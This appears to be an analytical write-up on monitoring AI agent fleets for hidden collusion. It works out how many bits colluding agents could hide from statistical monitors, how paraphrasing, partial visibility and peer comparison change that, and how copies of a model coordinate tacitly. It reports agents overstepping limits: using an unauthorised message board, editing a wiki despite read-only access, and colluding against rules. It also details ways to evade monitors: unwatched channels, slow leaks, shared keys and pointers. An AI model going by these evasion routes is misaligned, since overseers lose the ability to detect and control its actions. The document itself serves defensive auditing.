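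A probe that recognises instructions is still useful to an operator that can't see them all, for example if an outsider has slipped one into a document. It can also respond to a goal that no instruction mentions. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights, the probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold they had set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups.

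The evidence is weaker for collusion that the agents were not told to engage in. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that approved each other's work although a software fault had kept them from checking it properly. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. Only two of the 229 suspicious rounds contained any open reasoning about coordination. Some of the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded, which would make the low scores less of a failure for the probes.

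### Ghanem's five signals and the frontier

Ghanem's August 2026 paper proposes a detector for an operator that can't see inside its suppliers' agents. It combines five signals:

- mutual information between an agent's output and the outcome, estimated across many runs;
- a permutation test, which shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real pattern of outcomes is unusual compared with the shuffled ones;
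- shifts in the frequency of words and phrases;
- the timing of messages and the rate of actions;
- the order of tool calls and the variety of their contents.

A sender that avoids one of these tests may still fail another, so it makes sense to combine them. But mutual information is meant to be the main signal, and encryption with a shared key defeats it. The permutation test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but an honest firm with low costs should win more often than its rivals, so an operator would have to shuffle only among comparable firms.

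A classifier combines the signals into one score, and honest runs determine the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the standard method needs at least 999 honest runs, and they must resemble the runs being monitored. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee votes to code reviews, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 2.5%, and the reverse move produced 4%.

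Ghanem had not yet run the planned experiments, and the paper labels every number in its result tables an "illustrative placeholder" that measurements must replace. The figures for detection rates and for the effects of an adapting opponent and missing data therefore can't be cited as findings, even though the tables look like ordinary results.

In the theoretical part, Ghanem argues that there is a "frontier" rate, r*, in bits per round, below which no monitor without access to the models can do better than chance and above which detection becomes feasible. The reasoning is that relative entropy limits detection, and a sender can keep relative entropy small by hiding little information.

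This gives a fixed positive frontier only if the record has a fixed length or the sender imitates honest output exactly. Otherwise, the safe rate falls as the record grows, following the square-root law. With *s* = 0.5, one message per round, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and 50% missed detections, the frontier is about 0.6 bits per round for 100 rounds, 0.06 for 10,000 and 0.006 for a million. Ghanem's own analysis of partial observation assumes that relative entropy adds up over messages, and this accumulation makes the frontier fall.

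The frontier, like the safe payload, must be defined relative to a risk standard, because the best monitor always does slightly better than chance when hiding is imperfect.

Ghanem also gets the effect of extra channels backwards. The paper says that tools lower r*, the highest rate that escapes detection, because they let agents spread the same payload over more places. But spreading makes the payload harder to detect, so r* must rise. If agents have four equally good channels instead of one and the monitor watches them all, the square-root law doubles the payload they can send undetected. For the same reason, a fixed format for tool calls should lower r*, although Ghanem says the format raises r*.

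The mistake matters because Ghanem tells auditors that r* limits how much information could have passed unnoticed. An auditor who followed the paper's reasoning would conclude that agents with more tools could have leaked less. Even after the mistake is corrected, r* limits undetected leakage only if the monitor is ideal.

The planned experiments include payloads spread over several sessions, which would fill a gap. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

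### Seeing only part of the traffic

A monitor often misses some messages, because agents also talk elsewhere or the operator stores only a sample. Suppose it sees a random fraction ρ of *n* messages, and the agents have spread M bits evenly over all of them. The monitor's record then contains ρ·M bits in ρ·n messages, so its pooled score shifts by

ρ · M · s / √(ρ · n) = √ρ · M · s / √n

and the safe payload becomes

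(z · √n / s) · 1/√ρ

Agents can therefore hide twice the payload from a monitor that sees a quarter of the messages. In the earlier example with 100,000 messages, that is 3,900 bits instead of 1,950. If the monitor sees only 4%, the payload is five times as large, about 9,800 bits. This agrees with Ghanem's result that the relative entropy available to the monitor shrinks to ρ times its full value.

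The rule assumes that each message adds separate evidence. If an agent makes a choice once and repeats it in every message, any single message holds all the evidence, so a monitor that misses three quarters of the messages loses none of it. If the trace appears only when the monitor compares two particular messages, a monitor that sees a quarter of the traffic has both only one time in sixteen. The safe payload then grows fourfold instead of twofold. Ghanem regards the simple rule as cautious because it overestimates the monitor's evidence when messages are correlated, but the repeated choice shows that it can also underestimate that evidence.

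The agents must also be unable to tell which messages the monitor sees. If they know the monitor never checks a particular channel, they can send the whole payload there, and no limit calculated from the visible messages will apply to it.

### Comparing an agent with its peers

An operator without a reliable baseline can compare agents with one another. Ker and Pevný developed this approach for images in *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (2014). They computed statistical features from all the images each person had shared, measured how far apart people were on those features, and ranked them by how isolated each was from the rest. The person hiding messages should rank near the top. The method needs no examples of hidden messages, and changes that affect everyone equally cancel out.

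Outlier detection depends on most people being innocent and differing only in ordinary ways. A fleet of agents can break both conditions. If 90 of 100 agents run the same model and the other ten come from honest suppliers that use a different one, those ten will look like the outliers. If the 90 copies have all learned to hide information, they will look normal because they are the majority.

A simple calculation shows what happens in between. Suppose the monitor subtracts the average score of a large group of peers from each agent's own average, and a share *q* of those peers hide as much as the agent does. The subtraction removes a share *q* of the signal, so

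safe payload = z · √n / [s · (1 − q)]

If half the peers are also hiding information, each agent can hide twice as much. If all of them are, comparing an agent with its peers detects nothing, however long the record is. Copies of one model with the same instructions can easily come close to the second case, since whatever leads one copy to a hidden convention is likely to lead the others to it.

Smaller colluding groups can also escape detection if a detector measures isolation using only an agent's nearest few neighbours. Four colluding bidders that behave alike, for example, may each appear normal. An operator can reduce the problem by measuring each agent's distance from more agents or by testing whole clusters.

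Mohsin and Rahman found false alarms from this kind of comparison when they rebuilt the detection step of AcMAS, a published system that flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that had refused to collude and 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly in private. The detector could measure only how unusual an agent was, and these agents were unusual because they had a special instruction.

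### When the monitor changes the messages

A monitor can also interfere with a payload instead of trying to detect it, for example by rewording messages or forcing them into a fixed format. Steganographers call such a monitor an active warden. Li and Craver's *A Square-Root Law for Active Wardens* (2011) extended the square-root law to this case.

Suppose agents have a million yes-or-no choices, such as which of two synonyms to use, and the risk standard lets them change 100. The monitor then flips a random fraction *e* of all the choices before passing the messages on. With the simple code from earlier, the agents write one bit into each of 200 elements, and each element now delivers only 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy. With the best possible code, a standard formula from information theory gives the number of bits that each change can deliver:

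log₂[(1 − d)/d], with d = 1 − 2^(−H(e))

| Share of choices the monitor flips | Bits delivered, simple code | Bits delivered, best possible code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,470 |
| 1% | 184 | 412 |
| 11% | 100 | 127 |
| 25% | 38 | 41 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A little interference hurts sophisticated agents most, because the best code relies on the positions of the changes, and flipping 1% of the choices adds about 10,000 changes that the receiver has to disregard. Flipping also removes the logarithmic factor from the square-root law. With the best code, 100 times the cover allows about 12 times the payload without flipping, but exactly ten times with any fixed amount of it. The growth exponent stays at 0.5 until the monitor flips half the choices, at which point the payload disappears.

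Altering the messages doesn't have to weaken detection, because the operator can store and test the originals while the partner agents receive only the altered versions.

Altering the choices that carry the payload is difficult because rewording leaves choices of meaning intact, such as which fact to mention. Ghanem cites Mathew and colleagues for evidence that hidden collusion can survive paraphrasing. In Shportko's experiment, a decoder could still read 55% of the paraphrased sentences. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, about 0.74 bits of the original three per sentence got through, so paraphrasing removed roughly three quarters of the payload. That reduction is useful, but a sender could make up for it by using about four times as many sentences.

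A fixed format is more dependable because it removes choices that agents could use to hide information. If a form removes three quarters of the free choices in a bid and the rest are equally good for hiding, the safe payload halves under the square-root law. An operator could then reword the few remaining free-text fields, but should still count the choices that the form can't remove, such as the price and the time of submission.

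### Collusion in the open

Some agents don't need to hide a message to coordinate. A supplier's agent might announce publicly that its factory is fully booked in March. The statement is true, customers have good reason to want it, and rival agents can respond by raising their bids for March. Ghanem recognises that coordination through true statements defeats tests for hidden messages. The words themselves contain nothing unusual, so a larger record or a better detector of the same kind won't help.

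The supplier's announcement has only its literal meaning, whereas agents with a secret convention about which true facts to mention can hide a message in a review. For example, opening with a strength could mean one thing and opening with a weakness another. A monitor might find this pattern by comparing many reviews with their outcomes.

When agents openly discuss their collusion, even a very simple text monitor can detect it well. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to such conversations from another study. The probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89. An operator that uses sophisticated methods to search for hidden messages should therefore still monitor the agents' ordinary messages.

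A detector can also miss a conversation because nobody knows it exists. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents with such a board can write to each other in plain language, and a statistical test of their official output would miss all of those messages.

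An operator can check whether an announcement like the supplier's is true and look at what happens afterwards. Nakamura and colleagues found that checking agents' claims against shared records significantly reduced the spread of false information from colluding groups. But the supplier's factory is fully booked, so the check will confirm the announcement. The operator then has to compare the March bids with costs, or with bids from suppliers that had no reason to respond to it.

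## Working through an estimate for a fleet of agents

Suppose 100 agents work on one platform and each sends 1,000 messages a day. The monitor adds up all their scores for 100 days and then gives a single verdict on the fleet, so its record holds 10 million messages. With a shift per bit of 0.5 and a risk standard of z = 3.09, the simple formula for agents, z·√n/s, gives

3.09 × √10,000,000 / 0.5 ≈ 19,500 bits

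That is 2.4 kilobytes, or about a page of plain text. If the agents spread it evenly, they hide one bit in every 512 messages, which is about two bits per agent per day.

Apart from the risk standard, which is a choice, the inputs are facts about the fleet and its monitor, and an auditor would have to check each of them.

| Input | Value here | Status | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
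| Messages, *n* | 10 million | Assumed | Count them in the logs and compare the total with billing or network records |
| Shift per bit, *s* | 0.5 | Assumed | Plant known test payloads in honest messages |
| Risk standard, *z* | 3.09 | Chosen (α = 0.001, 50% missed detections) | Measure the false-alarm rate on honest records |
| Growth exponent, γ | 0.5 | Assumed from theory | Plant payloads in records of several lengths |
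| Period the monitor pools | 100 days | Assumed | Read the retention settings and see whether scores survive a restart |
| Share of messages seen | All | Assumed | Send harmless marked messages through every channel and count how many reach the monitor |
| Error in the baseline | None | Assumed | Score honest messages from another week or supplier and see how far the average moves |

The false-alarm rate is hard to verify for a record this long. A direct test of α = 0.001 would take thousands of honest records of 10 million messages each, which no operator has. An auditor can measure the rate on shorter records and look for heavy tails in the scores, but must rely on the bell-curve approximation for the full record.

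### Measuring the shift per bit

The shift per bit needs the most careful measurement, because any error in it carries over in full to the answer. Dworetzky and Fridrich's experiments on photographs are a good model for this. They hid random payloads of 13 sizes in each image, from 3% to 100% of what it could hold, and repeated each size 100 times. For each size, they recorded the average and spread of the detector's scores.

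For agents, an auditor would start with messages that it knows are honest and that the detector has never seen. It scores them, then plants a known payload in copies and scores those. Suppose the honest messages average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the copies, with two bits planted in each, average 2.8. Two bits raised the average score by one standard deviation, so *s* is 0.5.

A small sample is enough if *s* is large. With two separate samples of *m* messages, one honest and one with one hidden bit per message, the standard error of the difference is √(2/m) standard deviations. To measure *s* to within 10%, the auditor needs about 3,200 messages in each sample if *s* is 0.5, and about 320,000 if it is 0.05. Comparing each message with its own altered copy should take far fewer, because the differences between messages cancel out.

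The auditor could also plant more bits in each message to get a bigger shift in the scores, but dividing by the number of bits gives a valid shift per bit only if the shift grows in proportion. To check this, the auditor should try one, two, four and eight bits and see whether the scores rise in a straight line.

Agents may have a better hiding method than the auditor's, so the auditor should test several methods and use the smallest *s* in the formula. Even then, the agents could have hidden more than the estimate.

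### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the same estimate and changes a single input in each row.

| Change | Safe payload |
|---|---|
| None | 19,500 bits |
| False-alarm rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001 | 27,000 bits |
| Monitor sees a quarter of the messages | 39,000 bits |
| Growth exponent of 0.8, scaled up from the one-day figure | 78,000 bits |
| Monitor judges each day separately | 195,000 bits |
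| Shift per bit of 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 195,000 bits |
| Baseline uncertain by 0.01 standard deviations | about 220,000 bits |
| Agents imitate honest output exactly | No limit from this method |

The row with the higher exponent starts from one day's record of 100,000 messages, which has a safe payload of about 1,950 bits. A hundred times as many messages allow about 40 times the payload (100^0.8). If the agents imitate honest output exactly, the only limit on what they can hide is the amount of free choice in their messages.

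Several inputs are likely to be wrong at once, and it is tempting to multiply their effects. Judging each day separately multiplies the payload by 10, seeing a quarter of the messages by 2, and the uncertain baseline by about 11, which would make 4.4 million bits in all. That is far too high, because the allowance for baseline error adds to the allowance for chance and doesn't multiply it. For one day, the correct sum is

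(3.09 × √100,000 / √0.25 + 0.01 × 100,000) / 0.5 ≈ 5,900 bits

or about 591,000 bits (74 kilobytes) over 100 days.

The operator would reduce the total most by pooling data from the whole period, which would bring it down to about 239,000 bits. Seeing all the messages would alone bring it down to about 395,000, and an exact baseline alone to about 391,000. After pooling, nearly all of the remaining total comes from the uncertain baseline, so the operator should work on that next. An exact baseline would then bring the total back to 39,000.

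The estimate also depends on which agents are tested together. If only four of the 100 agents are hiding anything, a test of the whole fleet still lets them hide 19,500 bits. The operator can instead test each agent separately, with a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 per agent to keep the rate for the fleet at 0.001. There is then an even chance that at least one of the four sets off an alarm once they have hidden about 8,300 bits in total. If the operator can name ten groups of four agents that have a motive to collude, and one of those groups consists of the four hiding information, pooling the records of each group lowers this total to about 4,700 bits.

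### How long a steady leak lasts

An operator may prefer to ask how soon it would notice a leak of a given size. If the agents hide *r* bits in the average message, the monitor has an even chance of detecting them after

n = (z / (s · r))²

messages. The last column of the table gives the same number for a monitor whose baseline may be off by 0.01 standard deviations.

| Hidden bits per message | Messages until an even chance | Bits hidden by then | Time for the fleet | Messages with an uncertain baseline |
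|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | half a minute | 40 |
| 0.1 | 3,800 | 380 | about an hour | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 380,000 | 3,800 | four days | never |
| 0.001 | 38 million | 38,000 | about a year | never |

An agent that leaks at a tenth of the rate gets ten times as much out before the monitor has an even chance of detecting it, but takes a hundred times as long. Leaking more slowly therefore helps the agents only if their job lasts long enough. At 0.001 bits per message, a fleet that works for 100 days would pass 10,000 bits and finish well before the monitor has an even chance of detecting the leak.

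These figures assume the monitor tests the record once, at the point in question. A monitor that tests after every message needs a stricter threshold and takes somewhat longer to detect the exchange.

With the uncertain baseline, monitoring would not detect a rate of 0.01 bits per message however long it ran. That rate moves the average score by 0.005 standard deviations, which is half the allowance for baseline error.

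### What coordination needs

In the tests that Ghanem planned for bidding, peer review and code review, the colluding agents typically need to share only one to three bits per round. At three bits per round, a budget of 19,500 bits covers 6,500 rounds.

The formula can also be turned round to give the amount of cover that a payload needs:

n = (M · s / z)²

where M is the payload in bits.

| What the agents send | Bits | Messages needed | Time for the fleet |
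|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight bidders | 3 | 1 | about a second |
| A three-digit number | 10 | 3 | a few seconds |
| An encryption key | 128 | 430 | 6 minutes |
| A kilobyte | 8,000 | 1.7 million | 17 days |
| A megabyte | 8 million | 1.7 trillion | 46,000 years |

The megabyte is 62,500 times as large as the key, but it needs nearly four billion times as much cover. The square-root law therefore severely limits a fleet trying to smuggle out a customer database but barely affects one trying to rig an auction. If the agents put all three bits for a winner's name into a single message, the monitor has about a 6% chance of flagging it at this risk standard.

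Small payloads can be very useful. The spectrum bidders described in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* used only the last few digits of a bid to name a market, and three digits carry at most ten bits. Two agents can also use a small payload to share an encryption key, then encrypt everything they hide afterwards, which defeats tests based on mutual information. A short payload can also be a pointer. Twenty bits can identify one page out of a million, and if the monitor doesn't watch that page, the agents can put the megabyte there in plain text.

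The protection against bulk transfer is also weaker than the 46,000-year figure suggests, because that figure assumes an exact baseline and a monitor with unlimited memory. If the baseline may be off by 0.01 standard deviations, the agents need about 394 million messages to transfer the megabyte, which this fleet sends in 11 years. They also need about 11 years if the monitor judges each day separately. They need about 90 years if the estimate is scaled up from one day's record with a growth exponent of 0.8. A fleet a hundred times as large could cut the 11 years to weeks or months.

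So an operator that maintains the baseline and keeps its records can reasonably expect a good monitor to stop agents from secretly moving large files, but it needs other measures against signals of a few bits. Alongside monitoring, Ghanem suggests limiting how often agents can act and disrupting their timing. Both reduce how much a channel can carry, although it is hard to reduce that below three bits when the agents have a legitimate reason to use the channel.

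### Agents that need no message

Agents may not need the three bits. If two people who can't communicate have to meet in a city, they may both pick the main train station at noon, because it stands out. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point or focal point. Copies of one language model have the same training and often the same instructions, so the same options are likely to stand out to all of them.

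Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players separately chose from the same set of answers and succeeded if they matched. The models often did as well as people or better, though people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer tended to depend on culture. Models from the same family matched each other more often than mixed groups did. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes hurt. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then picked the first answer listed. This didn't help it match other players because the experimenters had shuffled the order.

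*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups in a setting closer to real collusion. Up to 128 copies of a model took the same four-question quiz. Each copy had the answers to two of the questions in its private notes, and the instructions forbade sharing answers. All the copies could write on a common wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. One copy could therefore pass an answer to another only if both independently thought of the same title.

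Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy lacking an answer read another copy's page and then answered correctly, as a share of all the occasions on which a copy lacked an answer. Averaged over five models, this collusion rate was 17% with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. A simple method was enough. For example, about half of the titles that one model, Qwen3-8B, chose repeated the wording of the question.

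More copies help because a reader succeeds if any one of the many copies that hold the answer chose the same title. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for one model to 93% for another, mostly because some models posted answers far more readily than others. Across 14 models in groups of 16, more capable models did not collude more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could find the meeting place but obeyed the rule against sharing. They never colluded when the instructions forbade sharing, but did so 55% of the time when Tan and colleagues removed the rule.

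This matters for an estimate because agreeing on a convention often takes most of the hidden bits. Two agents need 20 bits to agree on one page in a million, but none if they both think of the same page. On the procurement platform, four copies of one model might each decide that the firms should win in alphabetical order. They would then need no hidden bits for a hundred rounds, instead of 200. None of these studies tested bidding agents in this way, so how often this would happen is unknown.

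Thinking alike lets agents pick the same option from a set they all know, but it can't give one agent a fact that only another has. The quiz answers were random numbers, so a copy could get them only by reading them, and a monitor watching the wiki would have seen them in plain text. A bidding agent can likewise guess whose turn it is to win, but not a rival's costs this month.

An operator can measure this kind of coordination much as it measures *s*, by giving isolated copies of a model the same choice and counting how often they agree. Tan and colleagues found that the behaviour of pairs predicted the collusion rate of groups of up to 16 copies with a median error of two percentage points. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than the pairs predicted, because copies also reacted to what others had written. For a fleet of 100 copies, a test on pairs is therefore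 more likely to underestimate collusion than to overestimate it.

Using different models helps reduce collusion. When Tan and colleagues mixed two models, copies of each model tended to choose their own titles, and the group colluded less than the weighted average of the two models run alone. A platform unintentionally loses this advantage when its suppliers all rent the same model.

### The size of real deployments

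The example fleet is not especially large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about 740,000 a day, which is seven times as many as the example fleet sends. At that pace they would have reached 10 million messages in two weeks. An earlier effort on a related problem, with nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours, was closer in size to the example.

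The case illustrates the size of a fleet, not collusion. OpenAI built the system so that agents within a group could write to each other openly, and says it monitored them throughout. The agents had no need to hide anything, and nothing in the account suggests that they did.

Still, the estimate gives a sense of the scale of the problem for a monitor of such a fleet. With the same *s* and *z* as before, 2.7 million messages allow a safe payload of about 10,200 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes. OpenAI's agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted, which would allow about 13,700 bits.

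Messages may be the wrong thing to count, though. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on the fluid problem, or roughly 48,000 per message, so they must have done most of their writing elsewhere, presumably in reasoning and code. Text that no other agent reads can't carry a payload between agents, but shared code and files can. If the agents could read all of each other's output, and every 1,000 tokens counted as one cover with the same *s*, the safe payload would be about 70,000 bits. An auditor therefore has to establish which output other agents can read before choosing *n*.

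Cost puts some limit on the size of the record. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a released OpenAI model, or about $3 per message. Bidding agents would cost much less per message because they think far less before they write, but 1.7 trillion messages would still be too expensive for any fleet of this kind.

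### Where such estimates usually go wrong

The allowed rate depends on the length of the record, which people often leave out when they quote a figure such as 0.002 bits per message. In the example, the same monitor allows 0.002 bits per message over 100 days, 0.02 over a single day, and 0.2 over one agent's 1,000 messages in a day.

The growth exponent affects the estimate when an auditor tests a monitor on a short record and extrapolates to a longer one. If the auditor measured the safe payload in 4,096 messages, the size of Dworetzky and Fridrich's largest sets, and scaled it up to 10 million, an exponent of 0.8 would give a payload ten times as large as the usual 0.5 would. The auditor should make the test record as long as the budget allows, so that the estimate depends less on the exponent.

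Laboratory tests tend to miss baseline error. The experimenter usually takes one batch of honest messages, plants payloads in half of them and trains the monitor to tell the halves apart. Both halves come from the same agents in the same week, so the baseline automatically fits the messages being tested. A monitor can do very well on such a test and then flag honest agents after the next software update. The auditor should require at least one test with honest messages from a later month or from a supplier not included in the monitor's training data.

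The last mistake is to treat a clean result as proof that the fleet is hiding nothing. The monitor has only an even chance of detecting 19,500 bits, so a clean result is weak evidence against even a payload of that size. If an auditor thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the fleet was hiding that much, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 5%. For a payload of 5,000 bits, the monitor would raise the alarm only about 1% of the time, so a clean result should hardly change the auditor's estimate. The monitor would almost never miss a payload of 40,000 bits, so a clean result almost rules one out.

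All of this applies only to messages that reach the monitor. Redwood Research notes that the OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 were supposed to be fully isolated from one another. An auditor who relied on the system's design would therefore have estimated that they exchanged no messages. Tan and colleagues describe a second board, on a public German wiki, where agents that were supposed to have read-only internet access made about 17,000 edits in May and June.

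The finding for the example fleet should therefore be a conditional range. If the inputs are right, the monitor would almost certainly have detected 40,000 hidden bits in the messages it saw, but would almost certainly have missed 5,000.
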